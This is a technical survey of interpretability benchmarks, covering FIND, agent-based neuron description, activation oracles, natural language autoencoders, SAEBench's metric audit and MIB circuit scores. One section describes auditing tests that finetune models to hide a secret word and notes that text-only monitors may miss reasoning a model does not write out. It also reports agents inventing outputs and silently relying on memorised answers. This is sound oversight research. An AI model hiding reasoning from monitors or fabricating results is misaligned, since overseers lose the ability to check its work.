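To score descriptions written in words, Schwettmann and colleagues finetuned Vicuna-13B as a judge. It reads a description and picks the matching example from three, one produced by the function being described and two by other functions of the same type. If the description is "maps countries to capitals", the examples might be Germany/Berlin, Germany/Europe and ruby/red. The judge makes ten of these choices for each function, and random guessing would get a third of them right on average. Given the correct description, the judge picked the right example at least 95% of the time for every type of function. On entities and relations, its scores for GPT-4's descriptions had a correlation of about 0.9 with those of human raters.

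The numeric threshold can be lenient. In another published run, the function drops from 9.7 to 0.7 around x = 5.7. GPT-4 wrote code that put the drop between −6 and 0, although it had already observed 9.7 at x = 0 and 8.05 at x = 5. The code is badly wrong over that stretch, but the stretch is a small part of the range, so the error is about 0.04 and the code passes. The threshold is even easier to meet for functions with a large constant term. For sin(x) + 10, code that always returns 10 misses the wave entirely but has an error of only 0.005.

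A vague description can still pass the three-way choice. Schwettmann and colleagues preferred this test to direct grading because GPT-4, as a grader, treated "transportation" and "road transportation" as the same description. The three-way choice can distinguish them, but only when one of the other two examples is a kind of transport that doesn't use roads, such as an airplane. Those examples come from randomly selected functions, and few of the 140 concepts involve such transport.

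### The scores from 2023

These are the success rates for agents that had to find their own inputs:

| Model | Numeric, code | Strings, code | Strings, words | Entities, words | Relations, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.78 |

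Schwettmann and colleagues report that the GPT-4 agent failed to adequately describe 48% of the functions. The Llama-2 models often invented outputs without running the function. In one case, the 13B model reported a value of 0.8 for "dog" and concluded that a function for journalism responds to physical objects.

The two string columns cover the same functions, so the difference between 0.23 and 0.82 comes largely from how the descriptions were scored. A description can be good enough to pick out the right example and still be too vague to reproduce the output. For entities, if the judge picks correctly when the description helps and guesses otherwise, a score of 0.56 means GPT-4's descriptions helped with only about a third of the choices.

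These models are several generations old, and published FIND scores for newer ones are hard to locate. The table has results from 2023, so it is a poor guide to what agents can do now.

### Ten supplied inputs, two of them related

GPT-4 tended to begin with simple words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal nothing about a function for arachnids or *The New York Times*. Schwettmann and colleagues therefore also tried supplying ten inputs per function, two related to it and eight unrelated. The success rates for GPT-4 were:

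| What GPT-4 had | Entities | Relations |
|---|---|---|
| Its own experiments | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| The ten inputs and their outputs | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Both | 0.89 | 0.92 |

For entities, the supplied inputs account for the whole improvement, and further experiments added nothing to the score. Two of the ten words usually produce high outputs, and GPT-4 only has to name what they have in common.

For relations, however, neither source alone did as well as both together, probably because a relation function returns "undefined" for most words. A function that maps gemstones to colors, for example, gives no useful output until the agent tries a gemstone. The supplied inputs show what kind of word the function accepts, and the agent can then experiment to work out the rule.

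Supplying examples is realistic in itself, since OpenAI also gave GPT-4 each neuron's top excerpts. But OpenAI had to search for those excerpts, whereas FIND takes its related words from lists written by people who already knew the concept. The 0.89 therefore measures how well GPT-4 names a concept from good examples, while the 0.56 also depends on finding those examples.

### Exceptions that the agents missed

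Two thirds of the relation functions have an exception, such as returning "undefined" for South American countries. Schwettmann and colleagues report that the agent almost never found the exception and wrote much the same description as for the function without it. The agent still scored slightly higher on the functions with exceptions. Only two of the ten choices test the exception, so a description that omits it can still score at least eight out of ten.

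A method can therefore get a relation score of 0.78 while missing nearly every exception. This matters because real neurons often behave irregularly in this way. Someone using FIND to test whether a method finds exceptions would need to draw more of the choices from the corrupted part, as Schwettmann and colleagues suggest.

### Functions with nothing inside

The main limit of FIND is that its functions are black boxes. An agent can observe outputs, but it cannot inspect weights, swap activations or check how a unit affects the rest of a network, because the functions are not part of a larger network. The small networks that approximate numeric functions do have internals, but the published experiments treat them as black boxes too. Schwettmann and colleagues describe the abilities FIND tests as necessary but not sufficient for automated interpretation. Many methods for describing neurons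 also use only inputs and activations, so failure on FIND is stronger evidence against them than success is in their favor.

A prompted language model also doesn't always implement the intended rule. Across the entity functions, words that people listed as related to the concept averaged 0.85 and unrelated words 0.08, so the functions mostly work as intended. But related words averaged only 0.38 for "hiking", and unrelated words averaged 0.71 for "the relationship of an element to its class". A description that fits the outputs of these functions could therefore be marked wrong.

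A more serious difference is that every entity function is based on a concept that already has a name in Wikidata, a public database of facts, whereas a trained neuron may not match any named concept. An agent that can recognise "road transport" from a function's outputs may still be unable to give an accurate description of a neuron that responds to an odd mixture of tokens.

The output neurons of an image classifier are an exception, because training assigns each of them a class. *CoSy* (2024) uses them to check a way of scoring descriptions. The score is how much higher the neuron's average activation is on images generated from the description than on control images, divided by the standard deviation on the controls. The correct class name should score high and a random one low. Hidden neurons have no assigned class, so success on the output layer may not carry over to them.

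### Agents in trained networks

In 2024, Rott Shaham and colleagues introduced MAIA, an agent that runs experiments on part of a trained network before settling on a description. *Beyond Top Activations* included MAIA in its comparison of methods for vision models. Describing 100 neurons cost about $65 in one model and $116 in the other, including repeat runs for 10 to 20 neurons that got no description the first time. No method in that comparison scored well, so the extra experiments brought no obvious benefit. *AnyBottle* (2026) describes MAIA as impractical for an SAE with thousands of latents but affordable for a shortlist of a few.

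Testing an agent on a trained language model requires another source of correct answers. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) used published research. They gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of circuits from six earlier analyses and asked it to work out what each component does. GPT-5 then matched the agent's descriptions to the published ones.

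The agent made about 14 tool calls per component, and its descriptions came fairly close to the published ones. But the same model did about as well when it received a fixed set of experimental results and wrote its description in one pass, so being able to run more experiments did not clearly improve the score, as with FIND's entity functions.

Claude had also memorised some of the answers. Without running any experiments, it could list the attention heads in the published circuit for indirect object identification and explain their roles. This memorisation would have been easy to miss, because Claude never mentioned recognising the task during the analysis and its descriptions didn't perfectly match the published ones. To see how much Claude relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed scrambled data into its results. Scores fell substantially only when more than 70% of the mixture was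 scrambled. The fall suggests that Claude used the evidence, but scores could have held up at lower levels either because it relied on memory or because it could interpret the results despite the noise.

Some of the published descriptions may also be wrong. Earlier researchers had labeled one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", but on 150 ordinary texts it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. FIND is less exposed to both problems because its code can generate new functions that no model has memorized, and the rule each function follows, such as reversing a string, is known.

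Haklay and colleagues propose a check that needs no published answer. If two heads have the same function, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. They scored groups of heads by whether heads within a group were more interchangeable than heads from different groups. On five tasks, the experts' groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21, the agent's averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, and random groups scored between −0.28 and −0.18. This checks whether the agent grouped the heads sensibly, but the agent could group two heads correctly and still describe them wrongly.

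### Planting an answer in a language model

Some newer tools translate activations directly into text. An activation oracle is a language model that receives another model's activations and answers questions about them. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains such models on questions about system prompts, yes-or-no classification tasks and predicting nearby text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the natural language autoencoder at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). It uses two copies of a model. One writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not explicitly reward true descriptions.

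A description can therefore work as a code that identifies the activation without describing it well. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev in which descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Linear probes were still better at classifying the same activations.

Researchers can check the content by planting something for the tool to find. Most often, they finetune a model to keep a secret word that it never writes, and the tool has to recover the word from the activations. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp ran this test on four oracles in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026). All four were most accurate when they scored each word on a list of possible answers, and this also gave the most informative measure of confidence. However, an auditor who doesn't know what a model is hiding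 will often have no such list.

A hit also means little without a count of false alarms. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) checked how often descriptions mention a secret word that belongs to a different model. This was rare for most words, but for one base model, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions where the secret was something else. A description that mentions "book" when it is the secret is therefore weak evidence that the tool detected anything.

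Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, use several tests with known answers on Qwen3-8B:

| Test | The known answer | What the description has to reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Secret word | a word that finetuning put into the model | enough for a judge to name the word in three guesses |
| Injected concept | a direction added to the activations at layer 12 | the concept that the direction stands for |
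| Misleading hint | whether a marked wrong option changed the model's answer | whether the hint was responsible |
| Fabrication | the model invented a value because it lacked the information | that the value is made up |

The hint test is the most demanding. The model reads 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. Bazzani and Mossing rerun the last question without the mark to learn whether the mark caused the error. The test's correct answer therefore depends on what the model would have done without the mark, which can't be determined from the text.

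Scores on all the tests Bazzani and Mossing tracked during training rose sharply in the first 100 steps and then diverged. The tool kept getting better at finding secret words and injected concepts for most of the remaining steps. It got worse at revealing how the model had solved a mathematics problem and when an author had written, even though reconstruction continued to improve. They suggest that training may replace details useful to an auditor with details that help reconstruction more. The hint score stopped improving early, and none of their changes to the method raised it much.

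The tool also made false claims. In one example, it attributed an announcement of a Korean-language event at Cornell to Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. When a judge rewarded true claims and penalized false ones throughout training, the tool produced safer but less informative text, such as "academic event or presentation announcement". Applying the reward only for the last 50 steps made the claims more accurate and only slightly vaguer, but the tool became somewhat worse at detecting injected concepts.

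Planting an answer inside a trained network is closer to real use than testing on FIND's functions, but the planted signal may be unusually easy to read. The standard injection test adds a vector as long as a typical activation at every token, whereas a thought that arises during ordinary processing could be much fainter or present at only a few tokens. Results also depend on how much text the activations are averaged over. Averaging over a longer stretch made secret words harder to recover, because the word shows up mainly at the start of the model's reply. For fabrications, averaging over more text helped until the stretch became longer than the invented passage.

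Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, so monitors that read only a model's text may catch less. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey's team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Lindsey adds that investigations of misbehavior often depend on finding which factors in the context drove a model's decision. The hint test covers a simple version of that question. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that activations may contain little of the answer, and they cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues (2026) in which several activation-reading tools were no more useful than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behavior.

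## SAEBench and the audit of its metrics

RAVEL, MIB and AxBench tested SAEs against other methods, but each used only one or two collections of SAEs. A low score could therefore reflect a poor SAE rather than a problem with SAEs in general. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with one another in *SAEBench*, using eight metrics on more than 200 SAEs of seven designs.

Until then, researchers had mostly judged a new design by how accurately it reconstructs activations with a given number of active latents. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a useless SAE can score well on this measure. With an unlimited dictionary, an SAE could have a separate latent for every activation it might receive. It would reconstruct each one perfectly with a single active latent, but its latents would not show what different activations have in common.

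The SAEs in the comparison have roughly 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, and the average number active on a token, known as L0, ranges from 20 to 1,000. All were trained on activations from a middle layer of either Gemma-2-2B or Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order. Most of the designs differ in how they limit the number of active latents. TopK keeps only the k strongest latents for each token, while BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so the number can vary between tokens. A Matryoshka SAE instead divides its dictionary into nested parts of increasing size, up to the full dictionary, and each part has to reconstruct the activation by itself. This encourages it to put general concepts early in the dictionary and specific ones late.

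### RAVEL with a learned mask

SAEBench includes a reduced version of RAVEL with three attributes of cities (country, continent and language) and three of Nobel laureates (country of birth, field and gender). It uses a trained mask instead of the original classifier to choose which latents to swap. Of the mask's 7,000 training examples, half are for changing the target attribute and half are for preserving another one.

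The mask makes it less likely that an SAE will score badly because someone picked the wrong latents. But the mask is trained with supervision, so the score depends partly on that training as well as on the SAE's latents. Karvonen and colleagues trained a rotation and a mask together without an SAE and got a Disentangle score of 0.87, compared with about 0.71 for one widely used Gemma-2-2B SAE. An intervention that does nothing should still score about 0.5.

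### Predicting whether a latent fires

The description score is a form of detection scoring. GPT-4o-mini describes 1,000 randomly chosen latents and then predicts which of 14 new sequences will activate each one. Two of the sequences are among those that activate the latent most strongly, two come from a sample that favors strong activations, and ten are random. The score is the share of correct predictions.

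Accuracy has the weakness that Oikarinen and colleagues found with rare concepts, though SAEBench reduces it by including four sequences that activate the latent among the 14. Answering "no" to all 14 would still score 10/14, or about 0.71, so a score of 0.84 is less impressive than it looks.

### The other six metrics

Loss recovered measures how well the language model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstructions replace its activations:

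(H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

where H is the model's prediction loss with the reconstructions (H*), with zeros in place of the activations (H₀) or with the original activations (H_orig).

Sparse probing trains a classifier on only one, two or five latents to detect a concept such as the language of a text or a person's profession. It covers 35 tasks from five datasets.

Feature absorption occurs when a latent for a broad concept does not fire on cases that a narrower latent covers. For example, a latent for words starting with S might fire on 95% of them and miss an arbitrary 5%. The metric measures how much of the concept other latents represent instead.

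The unlearning metric sets selected latents to negative values whenever they fire and measures how much this lowers the model's accuracy on questions about dangerous biology. It counts only settings that keep accuracy on unrelated subjects above 99%.

Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it can rely on gender. The experimenter sets the latents most associated with gender to zero and tests the classifier on all four combinations of gender and profession. The original classifier is less accurate than one trained without the bias, and the score is the fraction of that gap closed by zeroing the latents.

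Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) uses one classifier per category, such as "dentist" or "attorney". The experimenter sets the latents most important to one category to zero. The score is the drop in accuracy of that category's classifier minus the average drop for the other classifiers. SCR and TPP scores both depend on how many latents are set to zero, and "top-50" means that the 50 most relevant ones were.

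### Worse reconstruction, better scores elsewhere

On Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations less well than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, but in the usual range of sparsity they did best on absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. Karvonen and colleagues report that they also did best on sparse probing, although Neuronpedia's *SAEBench* page describes them as only near the best. A researcher who looked only at reconstruction and sparsity would have rejected the design that did best on most of the other tests.

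Increasing the dictionary size also improved some metrics and worsened others. With more latents, reconstruction and description scores generally improved for every design, but absorption and SCR got worse for most. Matryoshka SAEs were an exception on SCR, where their scores generally improved.

Absorption is a plausible reason. If an SAE has latents for "pig" and "mammal", both should fire on a pig. Training for sparsity rewards changing the "mammal" latent to "mammal except pig", so that only one fires. A Matryoshka SAE is less able to do this because the early part of its dictionary must represent the pig without the narrower "pig" latent.

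The advantage often disappeared when more than 200 latents were active, and on SCR it did not appear in Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues think the smaller model may represent concepts such as professions too weakly for the test to work. They also warn that their labeled concepts cover only a small fraction of each SAE's latents, which makes some metrics noisy.

### The smallest difference worth reporting

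David Chanin, one of SAEBench's authors, published an audit of its metrics, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, in May 2026. He examined RAVEL, the description score, SCR, TPP and two versions of sparse probing. The newer version, sae-probes, uses 113 datasets and tunes its classifiers more carefully.

The first check was to run each metric five times on the same SAE, a public one for Gemma-2-2B with 65,000 latents, changing only the random seed. The seed controls choices such as which examples the metric samples, so any spread in the scores is noise in the metric.

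| Score | Standard deviation | Mean | Deviation / mean | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL Disentangle | 0.001 | 0.706 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| RAVEL Cause | 0.019 | 0.676 | 2.8% | 0.075 |
| Description score | 0.004 | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.002 | 0.800 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.009 | 0.722 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| TPP top-50 | 0.021 | 0.094 | 23% | 0.083 |
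| SCR top-10 | 0.008 | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.031 |

The last column is for someone who runs a metric once on each of two SAEs. If one run has standard deviation s, the difference between two runs has standard deviation s√2. Because s comes from only five runs, a 95% test uses a multiplier of 2.78 instead of the familiar 1.96. The difference therefore has to exceed

2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 s

Suppose one SAE has a Cause score of 0.68 and another has 0.73. With s = 0.019, the threshold is 0.075, so a gap of 0.05 is not enough to tell them apart. Running the metric three times on each SAE and comparing the averages would help. Chanin's formula then gives a threshold of about 2.27 s, or 0.043, and a gap of 0.05 would count. (The paper's text gives a multiplier of 1.6 for this case, which doesn't match the formula.)

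In RAVEL, the Disentangle score is the average of the Cause and Iso scores. Cause and Iso have standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018, but Disentangle's is only 0.001. It would be about 0.013 if Cause and Iso varied independently, so their changes must be almost exactly opposite and cancel out in the average. This suggests that the learned mask strikes a different balance between changing the target and preserving everything else each time it trains. Someone who wants to know how reliably an SAE's latents change an attribute needs the Cause score, which is much less stable than Disentangle.

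For TPP top-50, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score. A metric with a low percentage in the table may still not be useful, because different SAEs may have similar scores.

### Following scores through training

For the second check, Chanin trained four very different SAEs, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, and ran the metrics on 28 snapshots of each. A sound metric should generally improve as an SAE trains, but TPP with 50 or more latents removed fell on all four. SCR top-20, the version in SAEBench's main results, fell on both BatchTopK SAEs.

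The remaining metrics mostly improved, but they separated the four SAEs much less clearly than reconstruction error did. For reconstruction error, the spread between SAEs was about 14 times the jitter between snapshots. The ratio was 5 to 7 for sae-probes, 2.6 for Disentangle and 1.8 for the description score.

Researchers usually compare SAEs that are much more alike than these. Chanin therefore trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, with three training seeds per version. This let Chanin divide the variation in each score among the setting, the training seed and the snapshot. Only seven of the 34 scores clearly distinguished the versions, meaning that the setting accounted for more than 20% of the variation. Random noise would exceed that level less than once in a thousand trials.

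Four of the seven were basic measures, three of reconstruction and one of how many latents ever fire. The other three were sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five latents and RAVEL Disentangle. Another 12 scores showed weak evidence of a difference. The total of 34 counts each setting of a metric as a separate score, and 14 of the 34 are versions of SCR and TPP, so the total makes the rest of SAEBench look somewhat worse than it is.

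Disentangle's inclusion among the seven is the least certain. The training seed accounted for 26% of its variation and the setting for 25%. Its rankings of the four versions from different seeds had an average correlation of only 0.20, compared with 0.67 for the two sae-probes scores. Chanin's estimate of chance also treats the snapshots as independent, although snapshots from one training run share a seed.

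When the SAEs were this similar, the metrics' rankings hardly agreed, with an average correlation of 0.08, compared with 0.44 for the four very different SAEs. The threshold of 3.93 s doesn't solve this problem, because it covers only the noise from re-running a metric on a finished SAE. Showing that one design is better than another also requires training each design several times.

### Synthetic activations with known features

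The third check compared scores with a known answer, because a metric can be stable and improve with training while still measuring the wrong thing. It used synthetic activations designed for testing SAEs, from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026).

The researchers begin with 16,384 random directions in a 768-dimensional space, each representing one true feature. To make an activation, they choose which features are active, scale each one's direction by a strength, and add the results. About 34 features are active at a time. Many features form trees in which a specific feature, such as "golden retriever", can be active only when its parent, "dog", is active. The researchers can then measure how closely an SAE's dictionary entries match the true directions and how accurately each latent detects its feature.

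Chanin trained 35 SAEs on these activations, using five designs and 4,096 latents per SAE, and built synthetic versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP. Sparse probing scores were higher when the dictionary matched the true directions more closely, with rank correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 on features that the SAEs had room to learn. The main weakness of sparse probing was saturation, since with 16 latents it was above 99% accurate on single features for nearly every SAE, even though average cosine similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

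TPP's correlation was about zero at top-10 and rose to 0.60 at top-500. However, it was even higher (0.71) for features that the SAEs were too small to represent, which should not affect a good metric. SCR's correlation fell from 0.65 at top-10 to −0.64 at top-500, where better SAEs tended to get lower scores. Even at top-10, SCR ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

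Chanin recommends abandoning both SCR and TPP. The case against TPP is strong because TPP failed all three checks. SCR top-10 did better on the main synthetic data. Its correlation ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 in further tests, but each of those used only five trained SAEs, too few for a precise estimate. Even so, SCR's score for the perfect SAE and the decline in its scores during training are serious problems.

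Two of the metrics that favored Matryoshka SAEs are therefore unreliable. The synthetic data separately support the wider conclusion about reconstruction, since Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents there despite poor reconstruction. Another design, Matching Pursuit, had the best reconstruction and poor latents. As the true directions overlapped more, its reconstruction improved and its latents got worse, apparently because it used the accidental overlap to fit the activations.

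How well Matryoshka SAEs perform depends on the synthetic data, though. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, with some features much rarer than others. Matryoshka, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs recovered 7% to 9% of the features, compared with 43% for TopK, although all four explained 71% of the variance. These features have no hierarchy for a Matryoshka SAE to exploit, and directions overlap more in 100 dimensions than in 768. Nobody knows which set-up is closer to a real language model.

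In both experiments, SAEs failed even though the activations were exactly the kind of sum they are supposed to decompose. In SynthSAEBench, supervised probes detected the features with an average F1 of 0.97, while the best SAEs reached about 0.88. The activations therefore contained the information needed to detect the features, and the shortfall came from the SAEs.

### Scores without a known answer

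The synthetic check used random directions as features, so it could not cover RAVEL or the description score. RAVEL needs a language model whose answers can change, and the description score needs features whose meanings can be put into words. Both scores have low noise, but that alone does not show that they rise when an SAE finds more of the model's real features. Chanin also left absorption and unlearning out of the check.

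A partial substitute is to damage an SAE and see whether the score falls. Chanin tested two damaged versions of a public SAE. One had its dictionary entries shuffled, so that its latents still fired on the same text but each was paired with the wrong direction. The other had random weights and sparsity matched to the original.

| Score | Original | Shuffled dictionary | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
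| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Description score | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL Disentangle | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Sparse probing and the description score depend only on when latents fire, so neither detected that every direction was wrong. This is a serious gap for anyone planning to steer with those directions. The description score for random weights is also close to the 71% expected from always answering "no".

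RAVEL did detect the damage. Its score fell well below 0.5, the score expected from an intervention that does nothing, probably because SAEBench replaces the original activation with the SAE's reconstruction during the swap. With a shuffled dictionary, the reconstruction is wrong, and the model is likely to lose the attributes that should have stayed the same.

Korznikov and colleagues damaged SAEs more subtly, by holding some parts at or near random values during training. In the mildest version, each dictionary entry had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. These SAEs scored about as well as fully trained ones, at 0.87 against 0.90 on descriptions and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current metrics can't confirm that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

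However, the mildest version leaves more room for learning than its limit suggests. A random direction in 2,304 dimensions is almost at right angles to any given feature, but a dictionary entry that starts there can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature and stay within the limit. With a completely random dictionary, BatchTopK SAEs scored 0.57 to 0.62 on RAVEL, compared with about 0.72 to 0.74 after full training, so they lost about half or more of their advantage over the baseline of 0.5. RAVEL can therefore distinguish learned directions from random ones, but a random dictionary with a trained encoder and a trained mask still scores fairly well.

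### Revised metrics

The most reliable metric in the audit, sae-probes, comes from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues trained classifiers on SAE latents under difficult conditions, such as scarce data and wrong labels. The latents sometimes helped on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement. A higher sae-probes score can therefore show which of two SAEs is better, but not that either is the best tool for detecting concepts.

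Chanin suggests that more datasets and better-tuned classifiers could also make the other metrics more reliable. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, propose changing what researchers measure. They argue that existing metrics lack a clear definition of what a whole set of features should look like, and propose that the features should form a basis of "atomic" interpretable units. They also introduce measurements meant to expose redundant latents and hidden polysemanticity.

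Another test is whether SAEs trained with different seeds find the same features. Chanin cites work by Paulo and Belrose in which such runs shared only about 30% of their features. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares this agreement with that between random dictionaries. With limited training, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity between dictionaries was still within 1.5% of the random level.

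SAEs may have found real structure even when their features disagree between seeds. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes work by Gerasimov and colleagues in which the unstable features clustered in small subspaces that recurred across seeds. The SAEs may have found the same subspace but divided it into different directions. That would be a failure under a score that matches individual dictionary entries, but a method that intervenes on the whole subspace could still use it.

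SAEBench is still widely used. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* calls it the standard benchmark for SAEs, and *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), published six months after the audit, computes all its metrics with it.

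## How circuit benchmarks work and differ from the rest

SAEBench's scores concern activations at a single layer, while a circuit describes how the parts of a model work together on a task, such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Mueller and colleagues built MIB with a circuit track, which compares methods for finding circuits, and a causal variable track.

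### Finding the connections behind "Mary"

Each component of a transformer adds its output to the running sum, where every later component can read it. Researchers treat each pair of sender and reader as a connection. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs, which makes 32,491 connections by the count in Mahale's *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026). (A head has three inputs, and the count treats each one as a separate reader.)

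The search also needs a counterfactual input. For this task, MIB replaces the second "John" with a new name, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, Bob gave an apple to". The sentence keeps its form but no longer favors Mary over John. The quantity to explain is the model's preference m, its score for "Mary" minus its score for "John".

The direct way to score a connection is exact patching. The experimenter runs the model on the original sentence, feeds this one connection the value it would carry on the Bob sentence, and records how far m falls. Repeating this for every connection is too slow for large models. Attribution patching instead estimates all the effects at once from a gradient:

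estimated effect = (a_u − a′_u) · ∂m/∂a_v

Here a_u and a′_u are the sender's outputs on the original and counterfactual sentences, and ∂m/∂a_v measures how strongly m responds to a small change in the reader's input.

Attribution patching can be wrong when the gradient changes between the original and counterfactual values. Suppose m rises by the same amount as a component's output until the output reaches 1, then stays level, and the output is 2 on the original sentence and 0 on the counterfactual. The true effect is 1, but the gradient at 2 is 0, so attribution patching estimates no effect. Integrated gradients address this by averaging the gradient at several points between the two values. The gradient is 1 between 0 and 1 and 0 between 1 and 2, so the average is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.5 × 2 = 1. MIB tests a version that moves the model's input from one sentence to the other in five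 steps, and a slower version that moves the activations one layer at a time.

The researcher then keeps the highest-scoring connections and ablates the rest by replacing their values with those from the Bob sentence. If the model still prefers "Mary" about as strongly as before, the connections the researcher kept are enough to produce the preference.

### Faithfulness at many sizes

MIB defines the faithfulness of a circuit C as

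f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m(C) is the preference when only the circuit is intact, m(N) is the full model's preference, and m(∅) is the preference with everything ablated. If these are 2.5, 3.5 and −0.5, faithfulness is 3/4. It can also exceed 1. Some heads in GPT-2 Small push against the correct name, and a circuit that leaves them out can prefer "Mary" more strongly than the full model does.

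The whole model has a faithfulness of 1, so this measure alone would favor huge circuits. Mueller and colleagues therefore measure faithfulness at ten sizes between 0.1% and 100% of the connections, and compute two scores from the resulting curve. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, and 0 is best. With sizes s₁ to s₁₀ and faithfulness F₁ to F₁₀, the sums in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) are

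CPR = Σ (s_{j+1} − s_j) · (F_j + F_{j+1}) / 2

CMD = Σ (s_{j+1} − s_j) · (|1 − F_j| + |1 − F_{j+1}|) / 2

The two scores can rank methods in opposite orders. Here are two invented methods, tested at only four sizes:

| Share of connections kept | 0% | 20% | 50% | 100% | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, method A | 0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| Faithfulness, method B | 0 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.345 | 0.545 |

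For method A, CPR is 0.2 × 0.45 + 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 1, and CMD is 0.2 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0. Method B's circuits exaggerate the preference for "Mary", which gives it a better CPR but a worse CMD than method A. CPR suits researchers looking for components that help with the task, while CMD suits those looking for every component that strongly affects the behavior, including ones that hinder it.

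This happens with real methods too. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compared its own new method with Matryoshka Attribution, which had the highest CPR and the worst CMD on the paper's tasks. On MIB, most of Matryoshka Attribution's lead in CPR came from faithfulness above 1.

MIB also builds different circuits for the two metrics. For CPR, it keeps the connections with the highest scores. For CMD, it keeps those with the largest absolute scores, so that connections with strong negative effects are included too.

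The formulas also give a baseline. If a method's circuits recover nothing at any size up to 50% and the full model recovers everything, CPR is 0.25 and CMD is about 0.75. Random circuits score almost exactly these values in many of MIB's tests. Half the weight falls on sizes between 50% and 100%, so small circuits affect the scores relatively little. A method whose circuits recover nothing up to 5% and everything from 10% onwards would still have a CMD of 0.07.

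### Counting connections when a circuit has nodes

Some methods select whole components, or single neurons in a component's output, instead of connections. To compare sizes, MIB uses a weighted edge count:

|C| = Σ (neurons of u in the circuit / all neurons of u)

where the sum runs over the circuit's connections and u is the sender. Suppose an MLP has 768 output neurons and 100 outgoing connections. Keeping the whole MLP costs 100 connections, and keeping 192 of its neurons costs 25. A method that selects connections could keep the three that matter and pay for only three.

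By the count above, an attention head in GPT-2 Small's first layer has 409 outgoing connections, or 1.3% of the total, so including just one such head would exceed the budget at the four smallest sizes. For this reason, MIB's node-level methods select neurons rather than whole components.

### Attribution with integrated gradients comes out ahead

Each cell lists CMD, then CPR, on the public test set. The color and science questions are the multiple-choice tasks from the causal variable track.

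| Method | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Colors, Qwen-2.5 | Colors, Llama-3.1 | Easy science, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 / 0.25 | 0.72 / 0.28 | 0.73 / 0.27 | 0.74 / 0.26 | 0.74 / 0.26 |
| Exact patching | 0.02 / 2.30 | 0.49 / 1.21 | 0.36 / 0.85 | – | – |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 / 1.20 | 0.15 / 0.26 | 0.07 / 0.85 | 0.09 / 1.00 | 0.11 / 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients, inputs | 0.03 / 1.85 | 0.02 / 1.63 | 0.08 / 1.16 | 0.14 / 1.05 | 0.11 / 1.04 |
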